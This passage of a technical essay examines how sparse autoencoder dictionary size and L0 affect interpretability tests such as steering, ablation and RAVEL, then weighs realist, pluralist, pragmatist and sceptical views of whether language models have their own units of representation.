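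A latent can also pass a practical test for the wrong reason. Kantamneni and colleagues found one latent whose label was about mathematical and programming notation, but which almost perfectly separated news stories by topic. They attribute this to the length of the texts.

### Steering

In its simplest form, steering replaces an activation $x$ with $x+\alpha d_j$, where $d_j$ is a latent's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength the researcher chooses. In a related test, RAVEL, the researcher copies some latent values from one input's activation into another's, such as from "Tokyo" into "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there. The score averages the edit's success at changing the intended fact and its success at leaving the others unchanged.

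Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores were best with an L0 above 400, well beyond the usual range of 20 to 200. They suspect that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, which makes them harder to edit separately. But a higher L0 also provides more active latents from which RAVEL can learn to select the ones to swap. A good score is therefore stronger evidence about the selected group than about any one latent.

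Within a narrower range, L0 may have little effect on test scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports RAVEL scores of about 0.72 to 0.74 for BatchTopK SAEs at L0s from 160 to 320. Doubling L0 can change which latents an SAE learns, so similar scores give little reason to prefer one set of latents over another.

Researchers can also steer without a dictionary, by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another and adding the difference to the model's activations. The labels on the texts determine this direction's granularity. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test of controlling a model's output language in which this method scored 84.5 and a similar method using SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap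 may not come entirely from the SAE. Still, researchers can steer a model without having found the model's own units.

### Ablation

Removing latent $j$ from an activation changes the model's loss by

$$\Delta_j=\mathcal{L}(x-f_j d_j)-\mathcal{L}(x).$$

This formula keeps the part of the activation that the SAE can't rebuild. If a researcher substitutes the SAE's edited reconstruction instead, the model loses that part too. Smaller dictionaries usually leave out more of the activation, so a researcher comparing sizes could confuse the effect of removing a latent with the effect of poor reconstruction.

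Karvonen and colleagues measured how removing latents affected classifiers rather than the language model's loss. In a test called spurious correlation removal (SCR), they trained a classifier to recognise professions from texts in which profession and gender coincided. They then removed the latents most associated with gender, usually 20, and measured how much better the classifier recognised professions. Most types of SAE scored worse as the dictionary grew, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved.

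Splitting is a natural explanation for the decline, because if the dictionary has divided a concept among 40 latents, removing 20 leaves half of it in place. But the decline also appeared when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number removed from 5 to 500, so a fixed limit of 20 doesn't fully explain it.

However, Chanin's audit casts doubt on the test. On artificial data, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs when 10 latents were removed. The rank correlation between SCR and how well an SAE matched the true features was 0.65 with 10 latents removed, but −0.31 with 50 and −0.64 with 500. SCR is therefore weak evidence that smaller dictionaries have better units.

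The next table shows which L0 did best on several of Karvonen and colleagues' tests. The last row covers a second ablation test, in which removing the latents for one class should harm only that class's classifier.

| Test | Best L0 |
|---|---|
| Explaining latents with short descriptions | often low |
| Sparse probing | moderate, or above 200 for SAEs with an L1 penalty |
| Removing a spurious correlation | moderate |
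| Editing facts (RAVEL) | above 400 |
| Removing one class without harming others | above 400 |

Some of this disagreement could be noise. On artificial data, Chanin found that the last test had almost no correlation with the quality of the latents when 10 latents were removed. But RAVEL was among the most repeatable tests in the audit, so its higher scores at a high L0 are harder to dismiss as noise. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. That is sensible for someone who needs one SAE for many tasks, but it isn't an estimate of how many features the model uses at once.

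### How dictionary size changes a count

Researchers often count the latents that pass some test of importance. Suppose removing a broad latent raises the average loss over a large set of texts by 0.10, and a larger dictionary replaces it with five latents that each fire on a different fifth of the same inputs. Removing any one of these might raise the average loss by only 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, the broad latent passes the test and none of the five narrower ones do, although the model is the same.

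Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report a count that may have been affected in this way. They studied how latents influence attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. A head compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from others and gives more attention to better matches. Liu and Deng calculated from the model's weights how each latent, acting as a query, would divide its attention among all the latents in the dictionary. They called a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention went to ten latents.

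By this rule, 53.8% of latents passed in SAEs with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 9B, but only 9.75% in SAEs with 32,768 latents for Llama 3.1 8B. These shares correspond to about 8,800 and 3,200 specialists per SAE, so the larger denominator can't explain the whole difference.

Liu and Deng suggest feature splitting as one reason. In their derivation, if a latent carries only a share $\alpha$ of the direction that a head responds to, its matching score is multiplied by $\alpha$. The derivation leaves out a step in their measurement that rescales each direction to a standard size. That step would undo the reduction if the smaller latents pointed the same way as the original, but splitting usually changes the directions too, which can also lower the score.

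For example, suppose a latent has a score of 13 with one key and 0 with all the others. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so in a dictionary of $N$ latents the matching key receives

$$\frac{e^{13}}{e^{13}+N-1}.$$

With 16,384 latents, the matching key gets 96% of the attention, and the latent passes. Now suppose two perpendicular latents of equal length add up to the original direction, and the key matches only that direction. Each latent has a cosine of 0.71 with it and scores about 9.2, so the matching key gets only 37% of the attention and neither latent passes. Even without splitting, the original latent would fail in a dictionary of 32,768, because the attention is spread over twice as many keys and the matching key's share falls to 93%.

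The size of this effect can't be inferred from the difference between Gemma and Llama, because the models and their SAEs' training also differ. Liu and Deng present splitting as a hypothesis, and a proper test would use SAEs of several sizes on one model. The number of specialists also depends on the threshold. When they lowered it from 95% to 25%, the share of specialists rose to 79.7% for Gemma and 28.8% for Llama, and the ratio between them fell from 5.5 to 2.8.

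### Does an effect show that the model uses the unit?

Liu and Deng also removed individual latents to check their predictions. They chose latents whose directions should promote a coherent group of words, and compared each with another latent of similar length that fired at the same place. Removing the chosen latent changed the model's score for its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other latent. This is strong evidence that those directions affect those words. But a mixture of features can also have an effect, so each direction may not be a single unit in the model.

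For a small change in the activation, the change in an output $y$ is approximately

$$\Delta y\approx\alpha\,\nabla y\cdot d ,$$

where $\nabla y$ describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If $d$ is the "blue square" latent from the earlier example, its effect is a weighted sum of the effects of "blue" and "square". Steering with it can make the output more blue and more square even if the network has no feature for blue squares. A broad latent and the narrower latents that replace it can likewise all change the output.

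An edit can even work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which a simplified version makes clear. Suppose direction $p$ is present at strength 1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones, but later layers ignore it. They respond only to a perpendicular direction $q$, which is always at zero on real reviews. A researcher picks the mixed direction $v=(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and copies its value from a negative review, $x'=-p$, into a positive one, $x=p$. The edited activation is

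$$x+\big((x'-x)\cdot v\big)v=p-(p+q)=-q .$$

The output changes because the edit has activated $q$. The researcher might conclude that the model uses $v$ to judge reviews, but neither part of $v$ affected the output before the edit.

Conversely, ablation can miss a latent that the model uses. If two latents supply the same information, removing only one may change nothing. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a latent is unused.

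### Controls with random networks and random latents

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. A second language model described each latent, then used the description to judge which tokens should activate it. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, these judgements scored similarly for trained and random weights. The same was true in a smaller model when they varied the dictionary from 16 to 128 times the activation's size and allowed 16 or 32 active latents. So a latent can be easy to describe without corresponding to anything the model learned.

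Several results still suggest that SAEs do pick up learned structure, though they don't indicate which dictionary size describes it best. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, while those from later layers of trained networks were less tied to individual tokens. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also wider for small models. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, across a computation inside the network, each latent depends on substantially fewer others in trained networks than in random ones. This difference appeared with ordinary SAEs as well as with the paper's own type. Gerasimov and colleagues also saw a collapse in stable latents in a random GPT-2.

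*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomises parts of the SAE. When the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, scores on the RAVEL editing test were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. When each direction could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value, the score reached 0.78. Editing can therefore succeed even when training can't move the directions far from their random starting values.

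But these directions aren't as random as that limit suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a learned perpendicular component of length 0.6, which can give it a cosine of about 0.6 with a given feature. Random directions almost never come that close. The fully frozen SAEs are the cleaner control, and their lower scores suggest that learning the directions helps with editing.

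### What can a researcher conclude from one dictionary?

Conclusions about a specific prediction or edit are the safest because they don't require latents to be indivisible. If a classifier built from a few latents recognises French in new texts, the activations contain information that distinguishes French, whatever latents another dictionary would contain. If removing a latent changes a particular output much more than a well-matched control does, that effect is real for the inputs tested.

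It is much less safe to draw conclusions about the number or importance of units, such as "the model has 12 features for cities", "only 10% of its features direct attention" or "this is the most important feature for the task". Changing the dictionary size could alter any of these conclusions, even though the model stays the same. A researcher making such a claim should repeat the analysis with several dictionary sizes and L0s, and preferably also measure the combined effect of related latents.

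The least safe conclusion is that a model lacks a concept because no latent matches it. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a "living room" latent from an SAE with about 131,000 latents. In English, it separated texts with the phrase from texts without it almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. On French translations of the texts, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent didn't fire at all on the French phrase. Someone who relied on this latent might conclude that the model doesn't recognise living rooms in French. Yet ordinary logistic regression generally performed better under such changes than the SAE probes did, which suggests that the activations contained information the chosen latents missed.

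A concept can also lack a latent of its own because of rarity, absorption or splitting. No dictionary size rules out all three, especially if SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hold.

Training a linear classifier on the full activations, with labelled examples of the concept, is a better test of absence because it doesn't depend on the dictionary. If the classifier fails at every layer despite plenty of varied examples, the model probably doesn't represent the concept in a form that a linear classifier can read, though it could still represent it in another form.

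## Does a model have an ontology of its own to recover?

The claim that a model has an ontology of its own has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the model has canonical units, so only one list of them is correct. In the weak version, the model has real structure that an analyst can get right or wrong, but more than one granularity can describe it correctly. For example, "dog" and "labrador" might both be among the model's categories. The Othello network supports the weak version, since "mine or my opponent's" clearly fitted its activations better than "black or white".

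Few researchers state the strong claim outright, but some research plans depend on it. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, describes a proposal to make AI safe by checking whether each of a model's features is dangerous. This could work only if a complete list of features exists. Smith also quotes an influential earlier paper's tentative definition of features as properties of the input that a large enough network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. The definition assumes that the input is already divided into such properties.

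Both claims are about the model, whose categories may not match the world's natural divisions. Philosophers call a grouping a "natural kind" if it reflects the world and not only the interests of whoever is sorting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives "footwear under $100" as an example of a grouping that isn't natural. But a network trained to recommend shoes to people on a budget could use exactly that category. Evidence about the world's natural divisions is therefore only indirect evidence about a model's ontology.

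### Realism and natural abstractions

Realists think that one privileged set of units exists and that current methods are getting closer to it. The theory of atomic features is the most developed version of this view for language models. Peng and colleagues also argue from human language. Linguists have listed concepts that nearly every language has a word for, such as "knee", "river", "red" and "to drink". Peng and colleagues suggest that anyone who has to describe many situations with a limited vocabulary will end up with much the same words, and that neural networks may be under similar pressure.

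The analogy is suggestive but not strong. All humans have knees and need to drink, so their languages may agree because their bodies and needs do. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that their uniqueness theorem shows what would follow if atomic features existed, not that they exist. They note that someone might find the conclusion so strong that it counts against the linear representation hypothesis.

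The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect different learners to learn similar concepts. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth observes that most details of a physical system make no difference far away. To predict how a box of gas will affect its surroundings, one needs its temperature, pressure and volume but not the position of every molecule, because collisions quickly wipe out that information. The hypothesis is that such short summaries exist for most things, that they are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that many other kinds of learners will acquire them too.

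Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a version of the last part. Two agents make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be measurements of the gas in two distant corners of the box. Suppose one agent's variable $\Lambda$ accounts for everything the measurements have in common, so that anyone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing more about $X_2$ from $X_1$. Suppose also that the other agent can work out the variable $\Lambda'$ from either measurement alone. Then $\Lambda'$ must be a function of $\Lambda$:

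$$X_1\perp X_2\mid\Lambda,\quad \Lambda'=g_1(X_1)=g_2(X_2)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\Lambda'=h(\Lambda).$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "independent of". The two measurements are independent given $\Lambda$, and $\Lambda'$ is a function of each. So $\Lambda'$ must be independent of itself given $\Lambda$. Only a constant is independent of itself, so $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. If both variables meet both conditions, each is a function of the other, and they differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds under small violations of the conditions.

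This is a good argument that some concepts are not just one observer's invention. But it doesn't determine a single granularity, because the variable depends on which observations we compare. Two hairs from the same dog share that dog's particular genes. Hairs from two dogs of the same breed share much less, mainly what is typical of the breed, and hairs from dogs of different breeds share what is typical of dogs. Each comparison could have its own natural summary.

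Wentworth seems to accept this, allowing in reply to a comment that people may have coarser or finer notions of snow. Wentworth claims only that natural abstractions don't shade into one another, so a rough indication is enough to identify which one someone means. On this view, each unit is real but there is no single correct level, which supports the weak claim much better than the strong one.

Another commenter distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one and thinks the success of science supports only the useful one. Even with a gas, tracking air currents inside the box would improve predictions a little, so someone has to decide when to stop adding variables. In a follow-up test on an artificial network of randomly connected variables, the information shared by two distant regions of 110 variables each could be summarized in about 3 to 10 dimensions. The summary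 was much smaller than the regions, as the hypothesis predicts, but its exact size again depended on the choice of cut-off.

### Pluralism and real patterns

Pluralists hold that several granularities can each describe something real. Dennett (1991) developed a test for this in *Real Patterns*, while discussing whether people really have beliefs, given that nobody has found beliefs as separate objects in the brain.

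Dennett's example is a picture with ten rows of ninety black or white dots. A program prints blocks of ten black and ten white dots in turn, which look like a bar code, and then adds random errors. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. According to Dennett, the picture contains a real pattern if some complete description of it is shorter than that, whether or not anyone has thought of it. "A bar code, except for these dots" is such a description if the list of exceptions is short enough. When a share $q$ of the dots is wrong, an efficient list takes about $900\,H(q)$ bits, where $H$ is the function used earlier for latents that are either on or off:

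| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

The bar code itself adds only a little to these totals, so it is still a real pattern when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but not when half are. Giving each possible picture its own name doesn't help, because there are so many that an average name would need about 900 bits.

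Dennett connects compression with prediction by imagining two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones relies on the simple bar code and accepts a high error rate. Brown has noticed some order in the errors and loses fewer bets, but needs longer to work out each one. Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance, and Jones replies that nobody gets rich by betting on an illusion. Both make money, and which pattern is better depends on how much time they have and how costly mistakes are. The latent for all base64 text and the narrower latents for its letters and digits could be related in the same way. The broad latent would give a rougher prediction of the next token with less computation, and the narrow ones would give a better prediction with more.

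The Game of Life is a second example, with more levels. It takes place on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. The rule is only about single cells and their neighbours, yet a shape of five cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, and an observer can predict its path without calculating the state of each cell. One could in principle build a computer that plays chess out of gliders and other shapes. Someone who recognised that it was playing chess could then predict its next move by thinking about chess, which is vastly easier than calculating the states of trillions of cells. The predictions about gliders and chess are less reliable than those about cells, because a stray shape can break the computer, but all three levels describe the same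 grid.

Dennett goes further. He thinks two accounts of a person's beliefs could predict equally well over the years but conflict over some important decisions, with no deeper fact to make one of them right. The weak ontology claim doesn't depend on this more radical view, because "dog" and "labrador" don't contradict each other.

Dennett's criterion can rule out units that capture nothing, but passing it doesn't establish that a unit belongs to a model. The criterion can't distinguish a pattern in the model's activity from a category the model relies on. A latent that mixes two correlated features can pass, because the correlation is real and the mixture helps to compress the activations. A pattern in the activations may also come from the text and play no part in what the model does next.

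### Pragmatism

Pragmatists choose the units that suit the task without trying to settle what the model's true categories are. Leask and colleagues recommend this for SAEs while remaining unsure whether canonical units exist. In a later review of the 2024 essay, Smith describes SAEs as exploratory tools for debugging, not as a way to find a model's "ground truth" variables. The best argument for pragmatism is that many uses need nothing more. If an engineer uses a group of latents to find the cause of a wrong answer and the repair works, it makes no practical difference whether another dictionary would have divided them differently. Dennett points out that scientists do this too, for example when they use Newton's mechanics because Einstein's would make the calculation harder for no real benefit.

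Usefulness often has an explanation, however. Dennett remarks that a nautical chart serves a sailor off the coast of Maine better than a road map of Kansas because the chart represents the coast accurately. Similarly, if one set of units keeps succeeding where others fail, the pragmatist should want to know what it gets right. Pragmatism also can't support the plan to check every feature for danger, since a set of units that is good enough for some tasks may leave out a dangerous feature.

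Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, takes a position between pragmatism and realism, on which natural kinds are the categories that serve both our own aims and those of a wide range of agents with different aims and abilities. For SAEs, this view would favour a latent that is useful for many unrelated tasks over one that helps with a single benchmark. Researchers could test this demanding standard, but they would still have to choose which tasks and agents to include. Franklin-Hall accepts that the principle is ultimately subjective, although the resulting categories depend much less on any one person's interests.

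### Scepticism about features

Sceptics think the units mainly reflect the method. Dorrell warns in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that SAE results reflect the tool's built-in assumptions as well as the network's behaviour. The paper's account of splitting and absorption is the best technical support for the sceptics' view.

A second set of pictures in "Real Patterns" shows how a method can create sharp units. The black dots are densest around five positions and thin out gradually between them. A program repeatedly picks three neighbouring dots in a column and gives them all the colour of the majority. After enough repetitions, the picture has bars with fairly crisp edges, much like the original bar code, although the starting picture had no edges. An SAE's activation threshold could similarly turn a continuous concept such as temperature into latents that are either on or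 off.

Smith's doubts are mainly about what the method is meant to find. The essay criticizes the strong feature hypothesis, which assumes that everything a network represents is a direction in its activation space, and that each direction stands for a single concept that people can understand in isolation. Smith argues that either assumption could be false. The counter in a computer program that repeats an operation has a definite job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had a similar variable, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it might never work out what it was for.

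Some knowledge may have no corresponding feature. Smith, following Dennett, calls this knowledge "tacit". For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, but the reason may not be represented in any single place. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model, but uses the example to show that a system can act on something without representing it explicitly.

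These arguments count most against the idea of a complete list of features. They are much weaker evidence that the features researchers have already found are artefacts, and Smith thinks there is good evidence that networks represent many interesting things as directions. In the later review, Smith says the essay should have been called "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". Smith finds a version that stays neutral about what the features mean more defensible, but still doubts it.

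Another of Smith's objections has weakened. In a comment under the essay, Smith argued that a sufficiently wide or well-tuned SAE ought to converge on ground-truth features if they existed, and knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy SAE has since converged on such features, but only with the correct L0 and number of latents. Nobody knows the correct number of latents for a language model, so convergence is possible but may not happen in practice.

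### Settings, stability and shared bias

Units that change with the dictionary size can still belong to the model, though sceptics sometimes argue otherwise. A microscope's magnification determines whether one sees a tissue, its cells or the structures inside a cell, but all of these exist whatever the magnification.

The microscope comparison supports some latents better than others, because views at different magnifications fit together. Blurring a sharp image of the cells gives roughly what one sees at low power. A latent for base64 fits together in a similar way with the latents for letters and digits that replace it. But latents with no counterpart in smaller dictionaries, and the gaps caused by absorption, don't fit together like this. Microscopes can also add things that aren't there, such as a bright halo around a cell, which disappears under a different kind of microscope. Mixing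 caused by a low L0 is more like the halo. The case for a unit therefore depends on how it changes with the settings and whether the model's structure can explain the change.

Realists can make the opposite mistake and treat agreement between learners as proof that the world has only one natural set of divisions. *convergent abstraction hypothesis* (2026), an essay written partly in response to Wentworth's ideas, compares learning with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both have to move fast through water, but the shape also depends on having a spine. Squid also move through water but have no spine, and they look quite different. Learners may likewise agree because they share data, architecture and training pressures.

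The essay gives an example from vision. People and image classifiers usually agree about which pictures show an apple, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label the apple a toaster. Their categories must therefore differ, even though they match on ordinary pictures. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, fooling them required changes that people could also understand, such as adding spikes to an elephant to make it a dinosaur. Some agreement between people and machines therefore depends on a detail of the machine's design.

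*SharedSAE* (2026) reports both kinds of evidence for a single dictionary that covers four language models. For 88 of 90 latents, one label, written blind, fitted all four models. This agreement is partly a result of training, which encourages the models to share latents. Training doesn't directly reward a latent for having the same effect in each model, so the results on effects are more informative. The same latent promoted overlapping sets of words in different models far more often than mismatched latents did, though the overlap was far from perfect. Latents that only detected particular tokens never worked for steering. A latent can therefore describe activity in two models without having the same effect in both.

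### Do the parts depend on the question?

Philosophers of neuroscience have argued over a similar problem. Richard Boyd proposed that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together, as common descent helps keep members of a species alike. Onishi and Serpico explain that Boyd was answering the worry that any grouping with fuzzy boundaries is made by people rather than found in nature.

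Craver replies in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that defining kinds by their mechanisms still involves convention, because someone has to decide which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms count as the same type, and where one ends and another begins. For example, a cardiologist explaining how the heart pumps blood will include the muscle and the valves, but one explaining the sounds in a stethoscope will also include the chest wall, which carries the sound. Onishi and Serpico examined two attempts to make Boyd's theory independent of such explanatory interests. They concluded that one was too weak to support some of the inferences scientists make, while the other still depended on those interests.

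But interests choose the question without choosing the answer. Once the question is how the heart pumps, it is a matter of fact whether blood still flows properly when a valve is missing. The same holds for a network. Let $g$ be a later step in the model's computation, and count two activations as equivalent if that step treats them alike:

$$x\sim x'\quad\text{if and only if}\quad g(x)=g(x').$$

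This divides the activations into groups in exactly one way, and the analyst doesn't set the number of groups. But the groups depend on the step. If one step makes "bark" more likely after any mention of a dog, and another makes "retriever" more likely only after "labrador", the model uses both granularities. That favours a kind of pluralism in which the model determines the levels.

In practice, a network's outputs vary continuously, so almost every activation would be in its own group. An analyst can ignore small differences, but must decide how small, and the groups are no longer unique. The effect of $x$ may be close enough to that of $x'$, and that of $x'$ to that of $x''$, while the effects of $x$ and $x''$ are too far apart. Most reasonable tolerances will give the same groups only where the effects are well separated, just as most rules gave the same answer for the well-separated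 clusters.

### What a claim of recovery has to show

A claim to have recovered one of a model's own units should therefore say which part of the model and which behaviour it concerns. It then needs four kinds of evidence:

- The unit depends on what the model learned. It should be absent when the same method is applied to a network with random weights, and methods with different assumptions should find it in the trained one.
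- It changes with the settings in a way that makes sense. If it splits in a larger dictionary, the narrower units should together cover the same cases, with no unexplained gaps.
- Later steps rely on it. Changing it within the range found on real inputs should change the behaviour as predicted, through a route that the model normally uses.
- It has the right breadth. Replacing one member of the category with another should make little difference to the behaviour, while crossing the category's boundary should make a large one.

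Dennett's example of a "Free Lunch" sign fits the last requirement. The sign will draw more people into a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its colour or typeface will matter much less than changing what people understand by it, so its meaning is the right level for explaining the crowd. Likewise, if replacing a labrador with a poodle leaves a model's prediction of "bark" unchanged but replacing it with a cat changes the prediction, "dog" is the right level for explaining that prediction.

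A unit that met all four requirements would be strong evidence for the weak claim. The strong claim also requires that no rival set of units do equally well. Interventions could sometimes settle this when reconstruction can't. Suppose a researcher measures how changing blue to red affects a network's answers about squares and circles, then predicts the effect for triangles. If the prediction is right, separate units for colour and shape would explain why, whereas under nine unrelated units for coloured shapes it would be a coincidence.

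Completeness is harder to establish, because the list would have to account for everything the model does, including what the SAE fails to reconstruct and any tacit knowledge that has no unit of its own.
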